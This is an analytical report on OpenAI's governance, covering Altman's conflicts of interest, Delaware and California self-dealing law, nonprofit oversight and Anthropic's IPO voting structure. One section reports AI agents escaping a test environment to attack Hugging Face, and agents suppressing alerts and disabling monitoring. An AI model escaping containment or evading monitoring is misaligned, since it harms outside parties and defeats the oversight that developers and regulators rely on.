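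If OpenAI pays only for power it receives, such a contract might cost it very little. Altman could still gain immediately, because a famous customer makes a company more attractive to investors. Mathur (2026), in *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round*, reports that Helion's valuation nearly tripled from $5.4 billion in January 2025. It is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from the talks with OpenAI, because Helion had also announced progress with its test machine and demand for electricity was growing throughout the industry. But an insider can benefit from OpenAI's reputation without causing a loss in OpenAI's accounts.

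Altman himself took part in negotiating the May 2024 deal in which OpenAI agreed to pay for Reddit's content. GeekWire puts the deal at $200 million. His Reddit shares had been worth more than $600 million when the company went public that year, so a 10% rise from that price would have added over $60 million to their value. He testified that the deal grew out of mediation under threat of legal action, that the board asked him to participate because he knew the background best, and that the directors kept final approval. If that is accurate, the board knew about the conflict and accepted it. Altman had sold the shares by the end of 2025.

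Molo also questioned Altman about OpenAI's $10 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras. The contract is fifty times larger than the Reddit deal, but Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth $3.2 million. Even if the contract had doubled the company's value, his gain would have equaled about 0.1% of the value of his listed holdings. The size of a contract is a poor measure of a conflict unless one also knows how much the insider could gain.

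Altman's investments also tie him to Brockman. Brockman has backed Helion, and the trial revealed that he holds stakes in two startups that Altman has backed, as well as a percentage of Altman's family fund. These ties make him a less convincing check on deals between OpenAI and Altman's companies, even though his own $30 billion stake in OpenAI might give him a reason to protect its interests.

### The Startup Fund, Sierra and corporate opportunities

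OpenAI launched the OpenAI Startup Fund in 2021 to invest outside partners' money in young AI companies. Altman, not OpenAI, legally owned the fund until 2024, when he transferred control to Ian Hathaway, one of its managers. OpenAI said it had put the fund in Altman's name because that was the quickest way to start it, and that he had no financial interest in it. Helen Toner complained in 2024 that he had never told the board he owned it.

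If both accounts are true, Altman made no money, but he had power that the directors did not know about. The owner of a venture fund influences which startups get money and early access to a lab's technology. A court that looked only for profit would probably find nothing to recover.

Delaware's corporate-opportunity rule bars insiders from taking business opportunities that belong to their company. In the leading case, *Guth v. Loft* (1939), the president of a candy company acquired Pepsi-Cola for himself using the candy company's money and staff, and the court made him hand over his Pepsi shares. In general, an officer or director may not take an opportunity if the company could afford it, it is in the company's line of business, the company has an interest in it, and taking it would conflict with his duties. The company can turn an opportunity down, and Delaware also lets it give up its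 claim to whole categories of opportunities in advance.

Altman's 2021 investment in Helion would be a weak case under this rule, because OpenAI was not then in the business of building power plants. The Startup Fund would have been a much stronger case if Altman had kept the returns, since it used OpenAI's name and expertise. Other cases would depend on when the insider invested. GeekWire relays a report that in 2025 Altman approached Stoke Space, a rocket maker he had invested in through his family office, about building data centers in space with OpenAI. If he had bought the shares because he knew OpenAI was planning such data centers, he would also have been profiting from confidential information.

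Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, has a different kind of conflict. Before joining OpenAI's board, he co-founded Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents to other companies. If OpenAI offered Sierra a discount on its models, Taylor would have an interest in the contract. He would have as much at stake if OpenAI's directors were deciding whether to sell a competing product, but there would be no contract with Sierra to review. Sierra also matters when the board considers Altman's deals, because a director who depends on the chief executive for favorable terms may not be independent of him. A plaintiff would need evidence of that dependence.

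### Stricter rules for the charity than for its business

Section 5233 of California's Corporations Code restricts self-dealing by a charity's directors. It covers any transaction "to which the corporation is a party" and in which a director has a material financial interest, according to the text on FindHOALaw's *Corporations Code Section 5233. “Self-Dealing” Transactions; Interested Directors*. The attorney general or a court can approve such a transaction. Otherwise, the charity's disinterested directors must normally approve it in advance, knowing all the material facts, and the terms must be fair. The directors must also have concluded, after a reasonable investigation, that the charity could not get a better arrangement elsewhere. If they skip these steps, a court can order the interested director to pay damages, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *California Nonprofit Law*.

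A milder rule applies when a director sits on both boards but has no material financial interest. Under section 5234, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code*, the deal meets this rule if the board knows about the other directorship and approves the deal without counting the director's vote, or if the deal is just and reasonable. Altman's resignation from Helion's board would have made no difference under section 5233, because he kept his shares.

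California's stricter self-dealing rule, section 5233, probably does not cover Altman's deals. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and its agreement with California defines its directors' duties by Delaware law. Even if section 5233 did bind the nonprofit, it probably would not cover the supplier contracts, because OpenAI's business signs them and the nonprofit is not a party. Moving the business out of the charity therefore put most of the valuable contracts outside the rule's wording.

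Altman still owes the nonprofit a duty of loyalty as one of its directors. If he enriched himself by damaging OpenAI Group, he would also reduce the value of the nonprofit's largest asset, and an attorney general could sue him for that. The "special duty" in *Oberly v. Kirby* also lets the attorney general challenge a deal that independent directors have approved, and stockholders of an ordinary company have no comparable argument.

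### Delaware's 2025 amendment

The main rule for OpenAI Group is section 144 of Delaware's corporation law. The old version did not address fiduciary standards, which judges developed case by case, according to Goodwin's *Delaware Creates More Corporate Clarity* (2025). In March 2025 the legislature turned the section into a safe harbor, a set of steps that protects directors and officers from liability for a conflict of interest. In *Drakes Landing*, Vice Chancellor Cook was referring to this section when he wrote that he would almost certainly have dismissed the stockholders' case.

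Under the text in the Delaware Code, an insider's conflict cannot lead to damages or a court order against a director or officer if any one of these conditions holds:

- a majority of the disinterested directors, or of those on a committee, approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence, and everyone on that board or committee knows the material facts;
- most of the votes cast by disinterested stockholders favor the deal, and those stockholders are informed and free from coercion; or
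- the deal is fair to the company and its stockholders.

If most of the board has a conflict, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend the deal. The nonprofit has no stockholders, so it has no real equivalent to stockholder approval.

In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, decided in February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court rejected a constitutional challenge to the amendment and upheld both the safe harbor and its application to earlier transactions, according to WilmerHale's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026). The court reasoned that stockholders can still sue for breach of fiduciary duty, and that the legislature had changed only the standards and remedies. That is true, but a right to sue does little for a stockholder if the court can neither award damages nor stop the deal.

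The amendment covers transactions from before March 2025 unless a case about them was pending by February 17, 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law*. A stockholder who now brought the first case over the 2024 Reddit or Helion agreements would therefore face a safe harbor that did not exist when OpenAI made them.

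### A $500 million investment in Helion

The House Oversight Committee (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion. Some employees reportedly avoided the Slack channel about the proposal because they feared their messages might end up in court. OpenAI was not among the investors Mathur named in Helion's June 2026 funding round. But suppose OpenAI Group had invested on the reported terms, with the seven directors it had after the restructuring.

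Altman would have had a material interest. If the other six directors had none, four of them would have had to approve the investment. If one of the six also owned Helion shares, three of the remaining five would have been enough. Altman could have attended the meeting and argued for the deal without losing the law's protection.

Disclosure would have been the harder part. Section 144 would have required the directors to know about Altman's part in initiating and negotiating the deal, as well as his Helion shares. They would also have needed to know that a third of Helion would be worth nearly $12 billion at the new valuation, about seven times the value given for his stake at the trial. Brockman's interest in Helion would have mattered too if the directors were relying on his advice. If employees had kept a serious technical objection to themselves, the directors might have approved the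 deal without knowing a material fact, and Altman's recusal from the final vote would not have cured that.

If four properly informed directors had approved the deal in good faith and without gross negligence, a stockholder could not have recovered damages from Altman because of his conflict, even if the price later looked absurd. Without a valid approval by directors or stockholders, Altman would have had to show that the deal was fair. Helion's June 2026 funding round, which valued it at $15.5 billion, would be useful evidence against him. An investment of $500 million at a $35 billion valuation buys about 1.4% of Helion. At the June price, that stake would be worth about $221 million, so OpenAI would have overpaid by about $279 million. Altman could answer that a large power contract with OpenAI would have made Helion worth more, or that the June investors had been too cautious. The June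 price was also not entirely independent, because SoftBank, one of OpenAI's main investors, took part in the round.

A judge who found the deal unfair could cancel it or order Altman to repay the $279 million. A plaintiff might also ask for Altman's profit, but most of it would be a paper gain on shares he already owned. The nonprofit would have borne about $73 million of the loss through its 26% stake in OpenAI Group.

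### Congress and ten states

The House Oversight Committee wrote to Altman on May 8, 2026, as part of an inquiry into whether nonprofits' money was inflating the value of companies in which their executives held stakes. It asked for a briefing and for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015, with a deadline of May 22. It also asked about the audit committee that OpenAI's new board reportedly created, after Altman's return, to review directors' and officers' conflicts. The Committee can investigate and propose legislation, but it cannot remove Altman or make him repay anything.

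Its letter relies on press reports and makes no findings of its own. It also describes the problem as a diversion of charitable donations, but an investment in Helion would probably have come from money that OpenAI had raised from investors. The request for the policies was still justified, because OpenAI promised the attorneys general in 2025 that it would have robust conflict policies, and outsiders cannot judge whether Altman's recusals met them without knowing what they require.

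Four days later, ten Republican attorneys general led by Montana's Austin Knudsen asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, to examine OpenAI's filings closely when it goes public. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* quotes their accusation that Altman has "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest". Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reports that they worried state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of the stock through pooled investments.

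These attorneys general were acting for investors. Neither Delaware nor California, whose attorneys general supervise the nonprofit, was among the ten states. A listed American company must generally disclose any transaction above $120,000 in which an executive has a material interest, so a public offering would reveal a good deal about Altman's investments but would not forbid them. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that OpenAI has since ruled out going public in 2026, which postpones that disclosure.

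### Private access to a model

Section 144 covers an "act or transaction" between a company and its director or officer, and defines a material interest as an "actual or potential benefit", which need not be money. An executive's private use of an unreleased model could fit both descriptions. California's self-dealing rule is much less likely to apply, because it requires a transaction and a financial interest.

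But the broader wording could help the executive, because section 144 forbids nothing. If he told the disinterested directors that he wanted to use the model for a political project and they approved in good faith, the section would protect him from a claim based on his conflict of interest. If he told nobody, he would lose that protection, but he could still argue that his use was fair to the company because it used very little computing time. Although a judge could test the price of Helion's shares by familiar methods, there is no obvious way to decide what would be a fair exchange for secret access to a model that nobody else can use.

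The safe harbor also does not stop anyone from asking a court to block an act that the directors approved in breach of the company's certificate, or one that violates an agreement with a government authority that binds the company. If the use of the model were a safety or security issue, directors who approved it as a favor to a colleague would break the mission-only rule in OpenAI Group's certificate. The agreement with California is less certain to support a challenge, because only the nonprofit signed it.

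## The first year of nonprofit oversight after the restructuring, October 2025 to December 2026

The restructuring agreements made OpenAI's nonprofit responsible for supervising the safety of everything the company builds, a larger job than reviewing its directors' private deals. In September 2026, about ten months after the agreements took effect, the advocates at Not For Private Gain (2026) compared twenty of OpenAI's promises with its publicly visible conduct.

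| Not For Private Gain's verdict | Promises |
|---|---|
| Kept (5) | California headquarters; control through Class N stock; unchanged mission; Charter on the website; SSC's power to require safeguards |
| Presumed kept (8) | Nonprofit directors' duties; charitable assets held in California; the six approvals; SSC's status and approval right; its chair's observer rights; meetings with the attorneys general; 21 days' notice; annual training |
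| Partly kept (1) | Protection of teenagers and other users |
| Possibly broken (3) | Mission-only rule; staff and resources for the nonprofit; independent majority on the company's board |
| Uncertain (1) | Conflict-of-interest policies and independent committees |
| Not yet due (2) | Second nonprofit-only director; annual public report |

The group opposed the restructuring, so its favorable verdicts carry more weight than its suspicions. But it could confirm only five promises as kept, and OpenAI could keep four of those by changing nothing, for example by not moving its headquarters. Only the fifth, which concerns the Safety and Security Committee's power to require safeguards, required anyone to act.

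### The Safety and Security Committee's record

Nearly everything known about the SSC's work comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in Musk's lawsuit on May 12, 2026. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, it had asked for more information before its final review, and waiting for that information also delayed the model. He added that the company had not pushed back.

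Kolter was under oath, and his account is good evidence that the committee reviews models before release and that the company waits for those reviews. The lack of resistance is harder to interpret, because the public does not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what caused them. OpenAI's executives may accept the committee's authority, or the committee may never have asked them to give up much. Blocking the company's best model during a funding round would be a much larger demand than asking for two more weeks of testing, and the committee is not known to have done that.

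Kolter was also talking about releases, so his testimony does not cover models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the SSC reviewed the company's February 2026 contract with the Pentagon. The answer would help show whether the committee considers who uses OpenAI's models, as well as whether they are safe to release.

In early September, OpenAI's written procedures still did not reflect the SSC's powers. The Preparedness Framework dated from April 2025, although OpenAI had committed to reviewing it at least once a year. It did not mention the split between the nonprofit and the company or the SSC's power to stop a deployment, so an engineer consulting it to find out whom to warn would not have learned that a nonprofit committee could overrule his managers. OpenAI had said in August that it would update the document.

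### Staff for grants, but not for oversight

The members of the SSC are part-time directors, so they need other people to read logs and question engineers. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) names five, who were to run grant programs, finance and operations. Two came from OpenAI: Wojciech Zaremba, one of its founders, and Anna Makanju, a former vice president. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone at the nonprofit worked on supervising the company. The nonprofit also had no chief executive, though it had been looking for an executive director since March.

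The agreements entitle the nonprofit to borrow the company's staff free of charge, and the SSC may have done so privately. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he may have meant only that it does no research of its own. Even so, he did not mention the nonprofit's oversight of safety, which was the most important power it kept in 2025.

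The nonprofit can afford more staff. The New York Times obtained its 2025 tax filing and reported on December 1, 2026 that the nonprofit held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than any other American charity. It began that year with about $14 million on hand, according to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The total consisted of $140.2 billion in OpenAI Group equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. Those rights are presumably the warrant that pays out if the share price rises more than tenfold. If so, outsiders now have an estimate of the warrant's value but still don't know how many shares it covers.

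Grants have grown from a very low base. The nonprofit gave away $7.6 million in 2024, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), and about $41 million in 2025. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and to making society resilient to AI, but set no time frame. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion over the next year. At that rate, the $25 billion would take 25 years to give away. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion of grants and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news brief.

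A private foundation the size of OpenAI's nonprofit would have to distribute about 5% of its assets a year, or more than $8 billion. The nonprofit has no such minimum because it is a public charity. It would also have trouble spending that much while almost all its wealth is in stock that isn't publicly traded.

Nothing reported from the filing suggests that insiders have taken the nonprofit's money. But Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that tax forms are a poor way to judge whether OpenAI's products serve humanity. They are an equally poor way to judge oversight, because a charity can account for every dollar without checking who has been using the company's models.

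Insiders could also gain if the nonprofit alone paid for something that all the company's owners should pay for. OpenAI reportedly proposed in July 2026 that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, 5% is worth about $43 billion. If OpenAI Group issued new shares, all owners would share the cost, and the nonprofit, which owns roughly a quarter of the company, would pay about $11 billion. If the shares came from the nonprofit's own holding, it would pay the full $43 billion, leaving employees and investors about $32 billion better off than if new shares were issued. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had not said which method it intended to use.

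### Three new directors

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run the digital bank Nubank and the bank BNY respectively, were joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. Both banks are OpenAI customers. The appointments brought the company's board to nine directors, of whom only Altman is an employee. Under the two-thirds rule adopted in 2025, any three of the other eight can now keep him in his job.

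The agreements also required the nonprofit to have, by late October, a second director who sat only on its board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano on September 9, about six weeks before the deadline. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI Report Card, a website run by critics of the company, calls the appointment the "bare minimum" and suggests it may have been a public relations move because it came during an uproar over OpenAI's safety. OpenAI's motive does not change the weight of Christiano's vote.

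Two of the nonprofit's eleven directors now have no seat on the company's board, compared with one of eight when the restructuring closed. Not For Private Gain counts six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market: Altman, Taylor, Vélez, Vince, Adam D'Angelo and the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi. If the other five voted to remove a company director and these six voted against it, the motion would fail by one vote. By the same count, the board was split four to four before the July appointments.

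These ties could make a director slow to halt a release or dismiss a successful chief executive, because a customer usually wants its supplier to keep shipping better products without interruption. They do not determine how anyone would vote, however. Vince's bank could buy its AI elsewhere, and he has his own reputation to protect.

Christiano's arrival may matter more for its effect on who can sue. If *Turner v. Victoria* protects the directors of a charity incorporated in Delaware, OpenAI's nonprofit now has two directors who could sue over a breach of charitable trust without challenging decisions they helped make at the company.

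### The word "safely"

Several accounts of OpenAI's first year accuse it of removing safety from its mission, citing a change in how its tax form described that mission. OpenAI had previously told the IRS that it wanted to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*, written by a scholar of nonprofits for The Conversation, pointed out that the form covering 2024, which became public in November 2025, omitted both "safely" and the phrase about financial return. The new text, quoted in The News International's *Why did OpenAI remove one crucial word from its mission statement?*, was to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

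OpenAI Report Card treats this rewording as part of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain, which is about as critical of OpenAI, concludes that the mission has not changed since the restructuring. Not For Private Gain is right about the law, because a charity describes its mission to the IRS in its own words each year, and rewording that description does not amend its certificate of incorporation. OpenAI had also long used the new wording elsewhere, and OpenAI (2026) repeated it in its policy agenda in June.

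OpenAI's stated mission did not originally include the word "safely" either. In its 2016 application for tax exemption, OpenAI described its goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", according to TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI’s growth raises questions about charitable compliance*. The application did include the phrase about financial return.

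For a case against insiders, the loss of that phrase matters more than the deletion of "safely", because the company's certificate now contains a separate rule on safety decisions. An attorney general could have quoted the phrase against directors who put profits first. He can still quote the earlier forms as evidence of what OpenAI told the government while it was collecting donations.

### The missing annual report

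OpenAI Group promised to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. It had not published one by early September 2026, and Not For Private Gain expected the first around the anniversary of the restructuring in late October. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since.

The group wanted the report to cover eight topics, including which decisions OpenAI counts as "safety and security", when the SSC has used its authority, which directors the company considers independent, and whether the nonprofit would keep its powers after a stock market listing. OpenAI could answer most of this without exposing trade secrets. But the agreements don't require it to cover these topics, and a report that described only the company's products and the nonprofit's grants might well satisfy the promise.

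### What the SSC knew about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a closed testing environment and spent about two and a half days attacking the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI did not realize the agents were its own until about a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

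This was the first serious test of whether the nonprofit would learn of a dangerous internal model. No insider is known to have directed the agents, so it was not an attempt at capture.

OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble since May. On June 27 the employees handling the problem linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI fixed it and resumed testing on July 7, days before the attack. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the SSC about any of this. OpenAI has said only that the committee will oversee its investigation.

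The SSC's chair relies largely on information that reaches the company's board. If the responders thought the June activity too minor to stop a test, they probably also thought it too minor to report to the board. The committee could then have remained unaware without anyone breaking a rule. If the committee did know about the earlier problems and let testing continue, its judgment is in question, not the reporting process. OpenAI could show which happened by publishing the dates on which it briefed the committee.

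The delay in detection suggests that an insider's misuse of OpenAI's models could also go unnoticed. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, yet OpenAI learned of it only through another company's disclosure. One executive running a model for a few hours at night would produce far less activity to detect. OpenAI has since tightened its monitoring, which should make human misuse easier to spot as well. But according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can do this on their own, a person who controls them might be able to instruct them to do it.

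### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, according to The Vanguard (2026). On November 16 he sued the nonprofit, OpenAI Group and 100 "Does" (placeholders for people or companies he may name later) in San Francisco Superior Court. He had promised that "safety will be prioritized" in the California Department of Justice's statement on the restructuring a little over a year earlier.

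Bonta's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it kept its experiments under strict control, while deliberately omitting from experimental models the protections it builds into released ones. He also alleges that OpenAI let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. His second claim is public nuisance, which covers harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. He argues that the danger of unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

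OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, and Bonta describes the Hugging Face attack as one of those incidents. IBTimes UK cautions that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it acquired through unfair competition and give up the resulting profits. He also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The penalties would total $400,000 if a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, or about $85 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,000 actions the agents took against Hugging Face. Both sums are small for a company worth $852 billion, so the injunction and the claim to profits matter much more.

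Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. In a passage of the complaint quoted by The Vanguard, he says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the other incidents, and the office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

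If this is accurate, it is the most discouraging news of the year for anyone relying on the restructuring agreements. OpenAI had promised California's attorney general quarterly meetings with senior managers and timely information about its operations, and no outsider has a stronger legal claim to know what happens inside the company. Yet he resorted to subpoenas, which he says produced little, and he now hopes for help from informants, as OpenAI's outside directors did in 2023.

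OpenAI disputes these allegations. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office and had published detailed technical and independent reports on the attack. He complained that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major lab has found. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also broken into other organizations' systems during tests, which supports his complaint, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious. The other labs' incidents are relevant to whether Bonta is being fair, but much less to whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

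### Why Bonta did not sue under charity law

The caption of the California Attorney General's complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance statute. Neither claim depends on charity law or on the memorandum, even though the two attorneys general had told OpenAI's board in September 2025 that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce that requirement.

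Bonta probably chose the easier case. To win under charity law, he would have to show that particular directors had breached their duties, and OpenAI would argue that Delaware's rules apply, under which carelessness is a breach only if it amounts to gross negligence. For unfair competition and nuisance, he can focus on what OpenAI did and told the public, without having to prove what any director knew. The memorandum would not have helped much either, since it sets no penalties and OpenAI Group never signed it.

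Bonta's choice makes the lawsuit less useful for restraining insiders. The lawsuit names no individual, and none of the reported requests would remove a director or change who controls the company. Any penalty against the nonprofit would come out of charitable funds, while the directors who were supposed to supervise the company would pay nothing. Bonta also refers to the nonprofit and the company together as "OpenAI" in the complaint, treating the supervisor and the business it supervises as a single wrongdoer.

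Suing both the nonprofit and the company has the advantage that a judge could bind both. The judge might order the nonprofit to give the SSC a staff, or require the company to report every loss of control to the committee. Better records of who runs experimental models and what those models do would also expose an executive who was using one for himself. Bonta could seek similar terms in a settlement.

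He can also still enforce charity law. He reserved his rights in the memorandum, has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable duties, and can question directors and employees under oath about whether the nonprofit is doing its job. The ban on "unlawful" practices would also let him cite a breach of another law in support of his existing claim. If he learns that the SSC received warnings and ignored them, he can add a claim against the directors responsible.

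### Delaware and the other states

Other officials have demanded information. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena in August and accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight" (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states asked the company for more transparency (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). OpenAI Report Card notes that in October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

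It is unclear whether Delaware's Kathy Jennings joined the coalition or has acted on her own. She obtained almost the same promises as Bonta and is better placed than any other official to act against the nonprofit's directors, because Delaware's courts can remove them for disloyalty, though not for carelessness. Those courts can treat consciously failing to act on warnings as disloyalty, so her case, too, would depend on what the SSC knew before July.

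## Anthropic's plan to go public and the founders' voting control, 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, three days after California sued OpenAI. The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed the offering. The company and a few existing stockholders had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock at the same price in a private sale. The initial public offering was the largest ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Falls Over 9% Day After Record IPO*.

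The buyers received a share of Anthropic's profits and very little say in how it is run. Seven co-founders control just over half of the votes on most stockholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects most of the board. Anthropic is not controlled by a charity that an attorney general could supervise, so a great deal depends on whether the trust can restrain the founders.

### Five classes of stock

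A company must file a registration statement with the SEC before it sells shares to the American public. Anthropic filed its statement publicly on October 26 and amended it in November. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock. Only one was for sale to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

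| Class | Holder | Share of profits | Votes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | Yes | General matters, with one vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | Yes | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | "Certain limited matters" |
| F | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company | No | General matters, with 50.1% of the total vote |
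| T | LTBT | No | Electing and removing the Class T directors, who are a majority of the board |

General matters include mergers, stockholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose.

Class N shares usually turn into Class A shares when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. If the seven technology companies sold all 313 million of the shares they bought in November, there would be 313 million more Class A votes, and each existing Class A vote would count for slightly less. The founders would lose no voting power, because the single Class F share has no fixed number of votes. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus, its weight adjusts so that it always comes to 50.1%.

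The voting rights of Anthropic's founders do not depend on their economic stake, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report. Founders of other listed companies often hold shares with ten or more votes each, and they lose voting power as they sell. Anthropic's founders have agreed not to sell most of their stock for up to a year. After that, they could apparently sell all of it and still control the general vote.

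### Four people out of seven

The members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority normally decides. Any four can therefore win a general vote by 50.1% to 49.9%, even if the other three and every other stockholder vote against them. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes the company's warning that buyers of Class A stock cannot change the result "regardless of how they vote".

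Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the founders' holdings at 241 million to 245 million Class A shares each, including some stock options. Together they come to about 1.7 billion shares, worth $141 billion at the offering price. That is roughly 13% of the $1.1 trillion value that The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives for all the shares outstanding. Four founders together own about 7% of the company but can outvote all the other shareholders combined.

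No founder can do this alone. Dario Amodei needs the support of three colleagues, whereas Fred Kirby needed nobody's. The founders also lose control of their block when they cannot agree. If one of them abstained on a merger and the rest split three against three, the Class F votes would generally be divided in the same proportions as the other votes. If 60% of the Class A votes favored the merger, 60% of the founders' block would also count in favor, and the merger would pass. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a letter by a lawyer who takes companies public, praises this rule as one its author would not have thought of.

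Some decisions within Founder LLC need more than a simple majority, according to Libnanews. That could protect a minority of the founders, depending on which decisions the requirement covers.

Benjamin Mann, a senior employee who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, has no part in the founders' vote, according to Protos, although the prospectus says he is "often referred to as a co-founder".

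### How the founders got their vote

The founders did not have this power when Anthropic began preparing to go public. The company wrote seven drafts of its registration statement, and the first contained no founder share. The trust held control because it could elect most of the board. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company was preparing to give its leaders extra votes for the first time. By September, Anthropic was asking stockholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

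The founders had an obvious personal interest in this change, since they led the company that created the share and would control it. Still, the law on self-dealing gives a plaintiff few grounds to challenge it. Anthropic described the arrangement openly and put it to a stockholder vote, the kind of conduct that Delaware's 2025 safe harbor rewards. Investors who bought in November knew about it. The Legal 500 contrasts this with the internet company Cloudflare, whose founders are defending a case in Delaware's Court of Chancery because they tried to add such control seven years late. A challenge to Anthropic's founders would probably need evidence that they withheld something important from the stockholders who voted.

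The trustees' view is less clear. If the advance notice rule in the 2024 certificate still applied and covered newly issued stock, they were entitled to notice, because a share with 50.1% of the votes just reaches the rule's threshold. They presumably accepted the plan, since Anthropic went ahead.

They had some reason to, because the trust kept its majority of the board and an unfriendly investor could no longer buy enough shares to win general votes. But in a dispute with the founders, the trustees now face a single block that wins every general vote as long as four founders agree, whereas before the change the stockholders could have been divided.

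### The seven seats

Anthropic's board has seven seats. According to The Tech Portal, the trust elects four directors through its Class T stock. The holders of Class A and Class F stock elect the other three, so four founders can choose all three.

The trustees had elected Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings by January 2026, and Hastings is now the lead independent director. A Reuters report carried by KSL also names Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Dario and Daniela Amodei presumably hold two of the three seats the founders control.

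The Associated Press has described a different arrangement, in which the trust elects three directors, other stockholders elect three, and the trust nominates the seventh, subject to a committee that the founders are expected to control. The cover of the registration statement supports the simpler version, because it describes the Class T directors as a majority of the authorized board. But Anthropic also wrote there that the trust "generally" has the power to elect and remove them, which allows for an exception. Both accounts would be right if the trust elects four directors but can fill one of those seats only with someone the committee accepts.

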